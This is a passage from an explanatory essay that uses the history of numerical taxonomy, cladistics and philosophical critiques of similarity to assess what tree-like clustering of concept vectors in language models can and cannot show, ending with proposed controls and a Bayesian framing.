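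Three groups published an alternative, independently, within thirteen months in 1957 and 1958. Several of these researchers had little evidence of descent to work with. A. J. Cain had studied land snails, which left few fossils, and G. A. Harrison wanted to compare ancient human skulls but had no justified way to decide which measurements mattered for evolution. Peter Sneath worked on bacteria, whose history was even more obscure. Sneath and Robert Sokal, who had developed similar methods with C. D. Michener, turned the idea into a general programme in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963) and revised it in *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973). Biologists call this approach *numerical taxonomy* or *phenetics*. It has a fixed order of work:

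1. Record many traits from many parts of each organism.
2. Give every trait the same weight.
3. Calculate the overall similarity of each pair.
4. Cluster the organisms by these similarities.
5. Consider evolution only after that.

Real studies used far more than five traits, but five are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Trait | Bird | Crocodile | Lizard | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | no | yes | yes | yes |
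| Separate fingers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Walks on four legs | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Feathers | yes | no | no | no |
| Four-chambered heart | yes | yes | no | no |

A common similarity score is the share of traits that match between two animals. It is 0.8 for the crocodile and the lizard but 0.2 for the crocodile and the bird. Average linkage joins the lizard to the frog, then adds the crocodile, and adds the bird last.

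The method had several attractions. Anyone with the same table and program would get the same tree, and critics could see which step they disagreed with. The groups were also useful for many purposes, because organisms that share many traits are likely to share others that nobody has measured yet. And the method avoided what seems like circular reasoning, in which beliefs about descent decide which similarities count as evidence of descent.

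Sneath later recalled working out the case for equal weights on a London bus. His argument was that some traits seem important only because many others go with them. Feathers, for example, come with wings, beaks and hollow bones. If a study records all of these traits, birds will group together without feathers being given extra weight.

Sokal and Sneath also argued on statistical grounds that using more traits should give a more stable tree. They treated the recorded traits as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome. If two species agree on 60 per cent of that population, an estimate from a random sample of 60 independent traits has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 60), or about 0.063. With 600 traits, the standard error falls to 0.02.

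### Equal weights that are not equal

In *Rainbow's End*, a presidential address to the Linnean Society of New South Wales, the botanist L. A. S. Johnson (1968) argued that this objectivity was an illusion. Before a computer can calculate anything, someone has to decide what counts as one trait, and that decision already assigns weights.

Suppose an anatomist records five details of the heart instead of one, bringing the total to nine traits. The bird and crocodile agree on all five heart details, and the lizard differs from both on all five. The crocodile now shares four of the nine traits with the lizard, for a score of 0.44, and five with the bird, for a score of 0.56. It is now grouped with the bird instead of the lizard, although every trait still has the same weight.

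This effect is small when the list of traits is long. If a crocodile and a bird agreed on 20 of 100 traits, adding four matching traits would raise their score only from 0.20 to 0.23. Sokal and Sneath also excluded logically redundant traits. But a long list dilutes such effects only if the extra details are spread evenly, and an anatomist who studies hearts will tend to record many details of hearts.

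Some traits do not apply to every organism. Johnson pointed out that a snake can sensibly be assigned a limb length of zero, but limb length means nothing for an amphioxus, a small fish-like animal whose ancestors never had limbs. The researcher also has to decide which parts of different organisms correspond. Comparing the surface areas of a moss leaf and a cycad leaf is reasonable in a study of photosynthesis but misleading in a study of descent, because most botanists think the two kinds of leaf evolved separately.

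Johnson showed how much these correspondences matter by comparing the whole numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, ...) with the odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7, ...). Compared position by position, the two lists match only at the first place, so their similarity approaches zero as they get longer. But if the trait is whether each whole number appears anywhere in the list, they match on every odd number and differ on every even one, so their similarity is one half.

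Johnson named eight decisions that lie behind any similarity score, and each has a rough counterpart in a concept heatmap:

| Decision in taxonomy | Counterpart for concept vectors |
|---|---|
| Which organisms to compare | The list of concepts |
| Which traits are relevant | The layer and token positions |
| How finely to divide the traits | Single dimensions, principal components or autoencoder directions |
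| Which parts correspond | Settled within one layer, but open between models |
| How to sample the organisms | The texts for each concept |
| How to sample the traits | The directions kept or removed |
| How to scale each trait | Centring, standardising or whitening |
| How to measure similarity | Cosine, distance or rank order |

The 4,608 numbers in a Gemma activation are a complete record of what that layer passes on, which gives a researcher an advantage over a biologist, who cannot record every trait of a crocodile. But the researcher still has to decide how to compare the parts of that record. Johnson made the same point about DNA, noting that even someone who knew every organism's full sequence would have to decide how to match the sequences up.

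### Similar in which respects?

Sokal and Sneath's statistical argument works only if there is a definite population of traits to sample from. Johnson denied that such a population exists, because any object has endless attributes, including its relations to every other object. Johnson invited taxonomists to try a general classification of Mao Tse-tung, a peanut, the Sphinx, an electron, a litre of alcohol and the star Achernar. Objects can be given a definite similarity score on a finite list of traits, but the score describes only their similarity on that list.

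The pheneticists answered that organisms are not like this odd collection. J. S. L. Gilmour and S. M. Walters, whose defence of the approach Johnson discusses, held that a general-purpose classification is possible when some powerful factor makes many attributes vary together. In organisms, that factor is evolution. The traits that interest biologists are strongly correlated, so different samples of them should give similar groups.

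Johnson accepted that the correlations are real but showed that agreement between samples proves less than it seems to. If someone describes a collection of everyday objects by many attributes that depend on where each object came from, almost any random half of those attributes will group the objects by country. The groups are stable only because of the choice of attributes. Resampling the dimensions of a concept vector has the same weakness.

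The distance measure is just as open to choice. Suppose skull A measures (0, 0) on two traits, relative to some baseline, while B measures (3, 3) and C measures (0, 5). The straight-line distance from A is 4.2 to B and 5 to C, so B is closer. Adding the two differences instead gives 6 for B and 5 for C, so C is closer. Johnson saw no reason in advance to prefer either rule, and quoted the philosopher David Hull's view that taxonomic space has "no intrinsic metric".

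### When different traits give different trees

Sokal and Sneath supposed that no large set of genes affects only one kind of trait, such as the traits of larvae or those of the skeleton. They therefore predicted that a tree based on larvae would match a tree based on adults of the same species, a property called *taxonomic congruence*. By 1968 several studies had compared such trees, and Johnson concluded that the prediction often did not hold very well.

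Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist sympathetic to phenetics, accepted that every classification is for a special purpose. Someone who wants to predict where mosquito larvae live should use a classification based on larvae. This position is consistent, but it gives up the hope of a single measure of overall similarity.

Biologists interested in descent face the same conflicts, but they can also ask whether each tree is right about descent. A larva and the adult it grows into have the same ancestors, so if trees built from larvae and from adults disagree about which species are most closely related, at least one is wrong about descent, though both may accurately summarize similarity. Jeong's two recipes gave almost uncorrelated tables for the same model, but there was no shared ancestry to use in choosing between them.

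Johnson also cited ten publications in which different numerical methods produced considerably different classifications from the same data. The methods sometimes agreed on the major divisions, but these were usually ones taxonomists had never doubted. Separating animals from tools is a similarly easy test for a concept heatmap.

Numerical taxonomy had some successes. One computer analysis considerably improved the classification of the heath family, though the classification it replaced was almost a century old. Johnson thought a careful taxonomist could have done as well, but recommended numerical methods for large problems with around 200 organisms, where human intuition begins to struggle.

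### A lineage that changes too fast

Clustering can also produce the wrong tree when the distances are accurate. Birds and crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with each other than with lizards. Suppose that birds have changed much faster since then, and that the distances (invented for illustration) are 7 between bird and crocodile, 4 between crocodile and lizard, and 9 between bird and lizard. Average linkage joins crocodile and lizard at 4, then adds the bird at (7 + 9) / 2 = 8, so the tree wrongly groups the crocodile with the lizard instead of the bird.

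The true branching history nevertheless fits the distances exactly. Let the branch from the shared ancestor of birds and crocodiles be 6 units long for the bird and 1 for the crocodile. Let that ancestor be 1 unit from the older ancestor they share with the lizard, and let the lizard's own branch be 2 units long. Adding up the branches along each path gives:

bird to crocodile: 6 + 1 = 7
crocodile to lizard: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4
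bird to lizard: 6 + 1 + 2 = 9

Three distances cannot prove that this history is right, because a tree that groups crocodile with lizard can fit them exactly too. Biologists therefore add a species that they know, from other evidence, to have split off earlier. Suppose that the path from the older ancestor to a frog is 5 units long. The middle column below shows what the distances would be if the bird branch were only 1 unit long, so that birds had changed as slowly as crocodiles:

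| Pair | Slow bird line | Fast bird line |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, crocodile | 2 | 7 |
| Bird, lizard | 4 | 9 |
| Bird, frog | 7 | 12 |
| Crocodile, lizard | 4 | 4 |
| Crocodile, frog | 7 | 7 |
| Lizard, frog | 7 | 7 |

The slow distances are ultrametric, so average linkage recovers the correct history. Bird and crocodile join at 2, the lizard at 4 and the frog at 7. With the fast bird line, crocodile and lizard join at 4, the frog joins them at 7, and the bird joins last, at 9.33. This tree wrongly makes the bird look more distantly related to the crocodile than the frog is. Its cophenetic correlation with the distances is still 0.80, which many readers would find reassuring.

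An additive tree avoids the mistake because it allows branches of different lengths. The distances between bird and crocodile and between lizard and frog add up to 14, while the other two ways of pairing the four animals each add up to 16. The two largest sums are equal, as the four-point condition requires for a tree, and the pairing with the smallest sum correctly groups bird with crocodile.

A method called *neighbour joining* builds on the same idea and works for many species. Instead of joining the closest pair, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

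Q(a, b) = (n − 2) × d(a, b) − R(a) − R(b)

where n is the number of species and R(a) is the sum of the distances from a to all the others. Subtracting these sums compensates for a species that is far from everything. Bird and crocodile score 2 × 7 − 28 − 18 = −32, and lizard and frog also score −32. Every other pair scores −30, including crocodile and lizard. Joining either of the lowest-scoring pairs leads to the correct tree.

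Concept vectors can have the same problem, even if they have no history of descent. Suppose the stories about one emotion share some peculiar content, such as old houses in stories about nostalgia, and this adds a component of length r to the "nostalgic" vector at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared distance from every other vector grows by r², just as the bird's three distances each grew by 5. Average linkage may then separate "nostalgic" from its closest relatives, while an additive tree fitted to the squared distances would only give it a longer branch.

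### Inherited traits, new traits and convergence

The German entomologist Willi Hennig proposed a different remedy, which became the basis of *cladistics*. Cladists group organisms by branches of the family tree, so a proper group contains an ancestor and all its descendants. To find such groups, they count only traits that are both shared and new. In the table of five traits, the crocodile and lizard both have teeth, separate fingers and four walking legs, but so does the frog. Their common ancestors probably had these traits and birds lost them, so sharing them is no evidence that crocodiles are especially close to lizards. Feathers are new, but only the bird has them. The four-chambered heart is the only trait that is both new and shared, and it groups the bird with the crocodile.

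A mouse has teeth, separate fingers, four walking legs, no feathers and a four-chambered heart, so it matches a crocodile on all five traits. Yet crocodiles are more closely related to birds and lizards than to mice. The four-chambered heart of mice evolved separately, which is an example of *convergence*, where separate lineages evolve the same trait independently. Convergence misleads Hennig's method as well as phenetics.

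Cladists deal with convergence by looking for the tree that needs the fewest changes, a principle called *parsimony*. Suppose two other new traits occur in the bird, crocodile and lizard but not in the mouse or frog. A tree that groups the mouse with the bird and crocodile needs five changes, one for the heart and two for each of the other traits. A tree that groups the bird, crocodile and lizard needs only four, two for the heart and one for each of the others, so parsimony favours the correct tree.

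Pheneticists also relied on using many traits. Convergence often affects parts of the body that serve one way of life, such as wings, so evidence from the rest of the body might outweigh the misleading similarities. This did not always work. Johnson described a computer analysis of the large group of fungi that includes mushrooms. The results were thoroughly unsatisfactory compared with a classification based on evolutionary reasoning, apparently because of convergence.

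Cladists again faced the charge of circular reasoning, because they used a tree to judge which traits were new or convergent, and used those traits to judge the tree. According to Sterner, Hennig defended this as "reciprocal illumination", in which biologists repeatedly check and correct the proposed relationships using evidence from anatomy, ecology and geography. In 1969, James Farris turned a similar idea into a computer procedure that builds a tree, gives more weight to the traits that fit it, builds another, and repeats. Such feedback can entrench an early mistake, so biologists still need independent evidence. Johnson's example of such evidence was that flowers adapted to pollination by birds cannot be older than birds.

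Many pheneticists answered that they had never promised to recover descent. A crocodile resembles a lizard more than it resembles a bird in most obvious ways, and for some purposes that resemblance is what matters. Johnson partly agreed. The group "reptiles" includes lizards and crocodiles but not birds, so it is not a complete branch of the family tree, yet biologists of the time found it useful. Johnson concluded that no single classification could be best for everything.

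### Philosophers on similarity

Nelson Goodman raised a more general doubt in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). Any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar tells us little. Once we name the respect, as in "these animals have the same kind of heart", the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman's example was luggage at an airport. A spectator may compare bags by colour and shape, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, but none of them is judging the bags' overall similarity.

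Satosi Watanabe made a similar point mathematically with his *ugly duckling theorem*. He treated every possible set of objects as a property that its members share. A bird, a crocodile and a lizard can form eight such sets, including the empty one. Each pair of animals appears together in exactly two of them. For example, the bird and crocodile are both in {bird, crocodile} and {bird, crocodile, lizard}.

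The same holds for any number of objects, n. A set that contains two chosen objects may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such sets. Another 2^(n−2) sets contain neither. Any two objects therefore agree on exactly half of all 2^n properties, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Among 171 emotion words, "afraid" would share as many properties with "joyful" as with "scared" (2^169).

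We have good reason to ignore most of these sets, since nobody needs a name for the property of being either a bird or a lizard but not a crocodile. But ignoring them requires us to say which properties matter more, and the theorem shows that similarity depends on that choice. Whitening the emotion vectors with their own covariance made every pair equally similar for a related reason.

W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) explains why similarity is nevertheless useful. It starts from Goodman's paradox about the invented colour "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect the next one to be green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, learning by induction requires distinguishing properties that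 we can extend to new cases from those that we cannot.

Quine suggested that people are born with a rough sense of similarity that groups green things together, for example, and that natural selection has made it fairly reliable. Science then replaces it with better standards. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biological theory places it closer to the kangaroo. For Quine, a mature science no longer needs a general notion of similarity, because scientists can name the structures or causes that matter. In the study of networks, cosine similarity may likewise be a reasonable starting point that a better account of the mechanism could replace.

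Psychologists replied to Goodman that people do judge similarity, and often agree, so something must determine which respects they use. In *Respects for similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) found built-in perception too narrow an explanation. They proposed that the process of comparison itself helps to determine the respects, and supported this with experiments. For example, comparing a crocodile with a lizard might draw attention to scales and legs, while comparing it with a bird might draw attention to hearts and nests.

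This reply lets psychologists keep studying similarity, but it does not give them a single overall measure of it. A heatmap of cosine similarities uses the same formula and dimensions for every pair, whereas people may change what they compare from one pair to the next. If they do, one table of cosines might not match human similarity ratings, even for a model with very human-like concepts.

### How the dispute ended

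Phenetics lost the argument about how to reconstruct evolution. Felsenstein (2001), in *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics*, writes that Sokal and Sneath's book prompted a great deal of mathematical work on clustering but persuaded few of the people who classified organisms. Hull, in his history of the conflict, treats cladists as the eventual winners. Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees*, disputes the importance of that victory and argues that the modern study of evolutionary trees from molecules developed largely outside the dispute over classification.

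The divide was never complete, since Sokal himself helped develop an early parsimony method. He and Joseph Camin tested it in 1965 on the well-documented evolution of horses and on a set of imaginary animals whose family tree was known. Biologists could therefore test a method on cases with known answers. *Latent Taxonomies* used the same strategy when it taught OLMo 2 a known tree.

Biologists also kept using distances, but as evidence of descent. *Inference of phylogenies, with some thoughts on statistics and geometry* describes three families of methods developed since the 1960s. Parsimony methods minimise the number of changes, maximum likelihood methods use a probabilistic model of evolution, and distance methods look for the tree and branch lengths that best predict the table of distances. Biologists still use neighbour joining, a distance method, when slower statistical methods would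 take too much computing time.

In a large study, Charles Sibley and Jon Ahlquist classified birds by how strongly DNA from different species bound together, which reflects the overall similarity of their genomes. Later work supported some of the resulting groups, including one that unites ducks with chickens, but rejected the songbird group Corvida. Its members belonged to several old lineages and resembled one another mainly because they had kept traits from the ancestors of all songbirds.

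Phenetic methods are still common where descent is not the main question and a useful grouping does not have to match a branch of the evolutionary tree. Botanists use them to separate closely related species that differ only slightly, and ecologists use similar techniques to compare communities of plants and animals.

### What a network might have in place of descent

The history of life does not depend on how anyone measures similarity. Biologists have evidence about it from fossils, anatomy and DNA, so they can call a tree wrong even when it summarises the distances well. A human category tree such as WordNet cannot provide the same check on a network, because it records how people classify things. A match between WordNet and a heatmap is therefore more like agreement between two taxonomists than confirmation from the fossil record.

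Training history is one possible counterpart to evolutionary history. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and calculate the concept vectors for each copy. Suppose all the animals had nearly the same vector at first, then birds separated from fish, and later robins separated from sparrows. This would be a real branching history, and researchers could observe it directly instead of inferring it from the final vectors.

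But concepts in a network are not isolated the way species usually are. Every training step can change weights that many concepts use, so sentences about salmon may keep changing the vector for "robin" long after birds and fish have separated. Plants that interbreed create a similar problem. Johnson had worked for many years on *Eucalyptus*, whose lineages repeatedly split and merge, and was convinced that it had no single best classification. The order in which concepts separate might also reflect how common the words are, and an early separation need not affect what the finished model does.

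Shared mechanism is another candidate. Two concepts would be related if the model processed them with the same components, which researchers could test by altering one of those components and checking whether the model's answers about both concepts changed. This would be more relevant to claim 4 than training history is. But shared mechanisms need not form a tree. A model might use one mechanism for "robin" and "penguin" because both are birds, and another for "robin" and "aeroplane" because both fly. A species normally has a single line of ancestors, but a concept could belong to several overlapping groups.

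It is also possible that nothing in a network corresponds to descent. Johnson thought that classification in criminology, industry and business would always be arbitrary to some degree, "however 'objective' we may cause it to appear", because those fields have no such underlying history. Without a counterpart to descent, similarity between two vectors could not be called convergent either, because convergence means similarity that does not come from common descent. Researchers could still test for groups and for a tree, and ask whether the groups help predict the model's behaviour, but not which of two equally good trees was the true one.

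## Other ways a matching tree can arise

Suppose a dendrogram of concept vectors has passed every test so far. Its groups are separate, they nest, and the tree matches WordNet far better than shuffled trees do. One explanation is that the model has a mechanism devoted to hierarchy, which places robins under birds and birds under animals and computes with those levels. But a model that had only learned which words appear together might also produce this tree, because people tend to write about related things in the same passage. How strongly the match supports one explanation over the other depends on how likely the match would be under each.

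### From word counts to a tree

Nava and co-author Matthieu Wyart have worked out the second explanation in the most detail. They counted how often pairs of nouns appeared within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words often meet by chance, so they measured each count against the chance level:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

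Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. M is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times that often, and never more than 2.

They then compared M with the number of steps between the two words in WordNet. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, because the path goes up to "animal" and down again. On average, M fell with distance d roughly as

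f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

so each extra step lowered it by about 71 per cent. Individual pairs depart from this curve, but the theory ignores those departures.

Four words are enough to show how a tree follows. With values from the curve, the table of M is:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
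| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

An *eigenvector* of such a table is a pattern of numbers that keeps its shape when the table multiplies it and changes only in scale. The scale factor is its *eigenvalue*. Take the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the plants from the animals. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105, and the other rows give 2.105 or −2.105 with the same signs as the pattern. The four eigenvectors are:

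| Pattern | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | 2.161 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | plants from animals | 2.105 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | flower from tree | 1.801 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | bird from fish | 1.801 |

Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, in effect uses the leading eigenvectors as coordinates and gives more variance to those with larger eigenvalues. The dot products between its vectors therefore approximate M. A heatmap of these vectors is close to a co-occurrence table, and clustering it would join flower with tree and bird with fish before joining plants with animals.

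Nava and Wyart prove that the same ordering holds for larger trees, as long as M is positive and falls with distance, and every word at a given level has the same number of branches. Any word outside a branch is equally far from the branch's two halves. If a pattern is positive on one half and negative on the other, its effects on outside words therefore cancel, so each split has its own eigenvectors. The table for a small branch is a corner of the table for a larger branch, and extending a symmetric table cannot lower its largest eigenvalue, so the leading eigenvalue for a broad split is at least as large as the one for a finer split. WordNet's branches are irregular, so for real words the result is only approximate.

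### How well the prediction holds

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and have one dominant sense. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting concepts such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the curve with those of two sets of word vectors. One set was word2vec-type vectors calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts, and the other was Gemma's whitened output vectors.

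In the organism example, the second eigenvector separated plants from animals in both sets, and the next ones made finer splits. The bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues in theory, so any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector. The researchers therefore scored the overlap between whole groups of leading eigenvectors instead of matching them one by one.

Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than they did when the researchers shuffled words across the whole vocabulary. They also matched it better than in a stricter control, which shuffled the 15 vectors only within their own tree. This control keeps all the similarities in the tree and changes only which word has which place, so the match does not come merely from having 15 related words. Seven-word trees allowed the researchers to test 144 starting concepts, and most of these also matched the theory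 better than in the stricter control.

The agreement was much weaker for middle-layer activations from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers obtained by giving each model a word on its own. Emotion heatmaps also use internal activations, but averaged over stories. The theory supports few conclusions about these averages, because its proofs cover word2vec-type vectors, not the training of a language model.

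The tests also compare Gemma with an ideal tree rather than with the word counts, so Gemma could match the tree for some other reason. Word pairs on which WordNet and co-occurrence disagree would be more informative. For example, "dog" and "leash" are far apart in WordNet but often appear together. Gemma's similarities on many such pairs would support the co-occurrence explanation if they followed the counts and weaken it if they followed WordNet.

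### A geometry derived from function

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start instead from the effect a concept vector should have. Adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. If it also raised the probability of "dog" relative to "eagle", it would be partly a vector for "mammal".

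Suppose that animal is (2, 0), bird is (2, 1) and fish is (2, −1), and that words for birds and fish have the same vectors as their categories. Adding the animal vector raises the scores of bird words and fish words by the same amount, 2 × 2 = 4. The difference between bird and animal is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that if vectors meeting their requirement exist, the difference between a child and its parent is always perpendicular to the parent. Bird and fish have a cosine of 0.6 because both contain the animal vector, so a heatmap would show them as a block.

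The researchers tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from the whitened output vectors of its words, looking for a direction on which the words scored high and about equally. They then subtracted each parent category's vector from its child's. As predicted, the cosine between this difference and the parent's vector was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. Without whitening it was not, so an ordinary cosine heatmap would not show this property.

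### Made-up hierarchies that pass the same test

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post from 2024, argues that whitening and high dimension produce this result for almost any hierarchy. Its example has six words, a to f. The first three are "bleggs" and the last three are "rubes", and a blegg can be a "lant", which here means only the word a. Suppose whitening has made the six word vectors perpendicular, each with length 1, and let a category's vector be the average of its words:

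blegg = (a + b + c) / 3, lant = a

The dot products of lant with blegg and of blegg with itself are both 1/3. Their difference is zero, so lant − blegg is perpendicular to blegg, even though the categories are meaningless. The same cancellation works for any list of words and any part of that list. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other, but in 2,048 dimensions even random vectors are nearly perpendicular.

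Park and colleagues also describe categories such as mammal, bird and fish as the corners of a triangle. The post's nonsense categories and random output vectors formed triangles too, as expected, since almost any three vectors in so many dimensions do.

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes several controls, one of which replaces each category's parent with a random category. This moves the cosine far from zero, because if the child and the false parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the false parent is −1/√2, or about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore cannot explain the zeros. Overlapping word lists still could, because lant's only word is also one of blegg's.

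Another control confirms this. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the true parents still gave cosines near zero. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to around −0.2, which is about what one would expect for averages of random perpendicular vectors (−0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as its child). With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near zero, because words in a real category share a direction and different samples of them give nearly the same average.

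The perpendicular pattern in Gemma is therefore more than an artefact of whitening or overlap, but it need not come from a mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart made artificial word vectors from their fitted curve alone, without a language model, and estimated the category vectors in the same way, including the 70 per cent samples. The differences between children and parents were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, though with more spread than in Gemma, and using random parents again moved the cosine away from zero. The artificial vectors contain the WordNet tree by construction, since the curve depends on distance in that tree. The link to text rests on the finding that co-occurrence follows the curve on average.

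### What survives of the original claim

The best evidence in Park and colleagues' paper comes from a test on unseen words, which does not depend on right angles. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words, then scored the remaining words and a set of random words. Under the theory, members should score 1 and other words 0. The unseen members scored close to 1 and the random words close to 0. After shuffling, the unseen members also scored close to 0. Gemma's output vectors therefore carry information about categories that extends to new words.

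In their heatmap of noun categories, sibling categories such as mammals and birds had clearly positive cosines, which disappeared after shuffling. This supports claim 1 and suggests a tree-like arrangement, at least among output vectors. The similarity between parents and children is much weaker evidence, because it remained after shuffling. If a category contains a quarter of its parent's words and each category's vector is the average of its word vectors, the two would have a cosine of √(1/4) = 0.5 even if the word vectors were random and perpendicular. A concept heatmap that includes both "animal" and "bird" could have the same problem if the same texts contributed to both vectors.

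In one experiment, the researchers added concept vectors to activations. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Park and colleagues explain that these changes equal the dot products of the added direction with the differences between output vectors, regardless of the text. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry in another way and provides less new evidence than it seems to. The changes for mammal–reptile pairs also had a standard deviation of 1.22, so some pairs shifted even though the average change was small.

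The results also cover only the final layer and, as Sakata and colleagues point out, only single-token concepts, so the method cannot place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The geometry may still be a useful description. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a sparse autoencoder that selects one direction, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and then selects the next direction from what remains. On artificial trees, this autoencoder preserved the relations within and between levels better than the standard autoencoders tested.

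### Broad distinctions come first

Training can also produce broad branches before fine ones without any built-in rule about hierarchy. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. One table of weights turns the item into hidden activity, and a second turns that activity into predictions. Each step is linear, meaning it only multiplies by weights and adds the results.

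A version of their example has four items. All of them grow, the canary and salmon can move, and the oak and rose have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. *Singular value decomposition* splits this table of items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength called its singular value, s. The time the network takes to learn a distinction is approximately

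t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the distinction's small starting strength. For a network with a single table of weights, the time is τ × ln(s / ε). With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the times are:

| Distinction | s | Two tables of weights | One table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
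| Oak and rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

When there are two tables, each grows in proportion to the other, so strong distinctions are learned at an increasing rate and sooner than weak ones. All the distinctions take about the same time to learn if there is only one table.

Between times 4.3 and 6.9, the two-table network has separated animals from plants but still gives canaries and salmon nearly the same hidden activity. A heatmap made then would show two blocks. The network would also give salmon a score of about 0.5 for flying, an error that disappears when it learns to tell the animals apart. Even after training, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the variance in hidden activity, so it stands out more in a heatmap.

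The tree comes from the data rather than from a bias toward trees in the network. When Saxe and colleagues used data with other structures, including categories that cut across one another, the network learned those structures instead. This weakens the analogy between training history and evolutionary descent, because a deep network trained on hierarchical data should separate broad groups before fine ones anyway.

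A similar result may apply to language models, which predict words rather than lists of properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a table of which words can follow which contexts. Under simplifying assumptions, including that training can adjust the word and context vectors freely, they show that these vectors come to reflect the table's singular value decomposition and that the model learns the strongest distinctions first. In their artificial sentences about organisms, the strongest distinction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

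*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies models trained on toy languages and finds that similarities in the last layer reflect meaning most strongly early in training. Later, they increasingly reflect which output the model has to produce, although similarities in meaning can remain visible in earlier layers. So if the last layer of a finished model shows no tree, later training could have removed one that was there before.

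### What each control rules out

A match is more informative when simpler sources of similarity fail to produce it. To test this, the researcher should put each simpler source through the same steps as the model's vectors and score every tree against the same human reference.

| Control | What a clearly better match in the real model rules out |
|---|---|
| An untrained network that reads the same texts | The texts and the network's design are enough without training |
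| Word counts from the same texts | The vocabulary of the texts is enough |
| Simple word embeddings, such as word2vec | Co-occurrence in ordinary text is enough, as far as those embeddings capture it |
| Random parents | Any pairing of categories would give the same geometry |

An untrained network is often a weak baseline. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in trained and randomly initialised versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. On a score where 0.5 is chance, the trained versions reached 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The random versions scored above chance because similarities among the input vectors partly survive multiplication by random weights. Averages over whole stories should keep more of this similarity than single words do, because stories about related emotions share many words. But a better match than an untrained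 network's cannot show whether the tree comes from co-occurrence or from a mechanism for hierarchy, since a model would have to learn either one.

For the emotion figure, the most direct test of the stories themselves would be to count the words in each emotion's 1,200 stories and cluster the counts. Hollowell identified most emotions from word counts, which suggests that the resulting tree could rival Claude's in matching the human one. If it matched equally well, Claude's match would be no evidence that Claude had added anything to the vocabulary of the stories. If Claude's tree did better, the improvement might still come from co-occurrence that Claude learned in training.

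Word embeddings can test whether simple statistics of text would produce a similar tree, and Anthropic's researchers expected that they would give similar results. One useful baseline compares the embeddings of the emotion words, and another averages the embeddings of all the words in each emotion's stories. Even a model that outperformed both might be using subtler statistics of text, such as word order. The result would therefore narrow the explanations without proving that a mechanism for hierarchy exists.

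The random-parent control tests right angles or parent–child links, so it doesn't apply to a heatmap of emotions that are all on one level. A study that does include parents should also run a control that shuffles the word vectors but keeps the category lists, because Park and colleagues' results show that overlapping lists can produce a pass on the random-parent test. The random parents should also be about as broad as the real ones, or the comparison may only detect a difference in breadth.

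### What a match does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a match on the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(match if there is a mechanism) / P(match if there is not)

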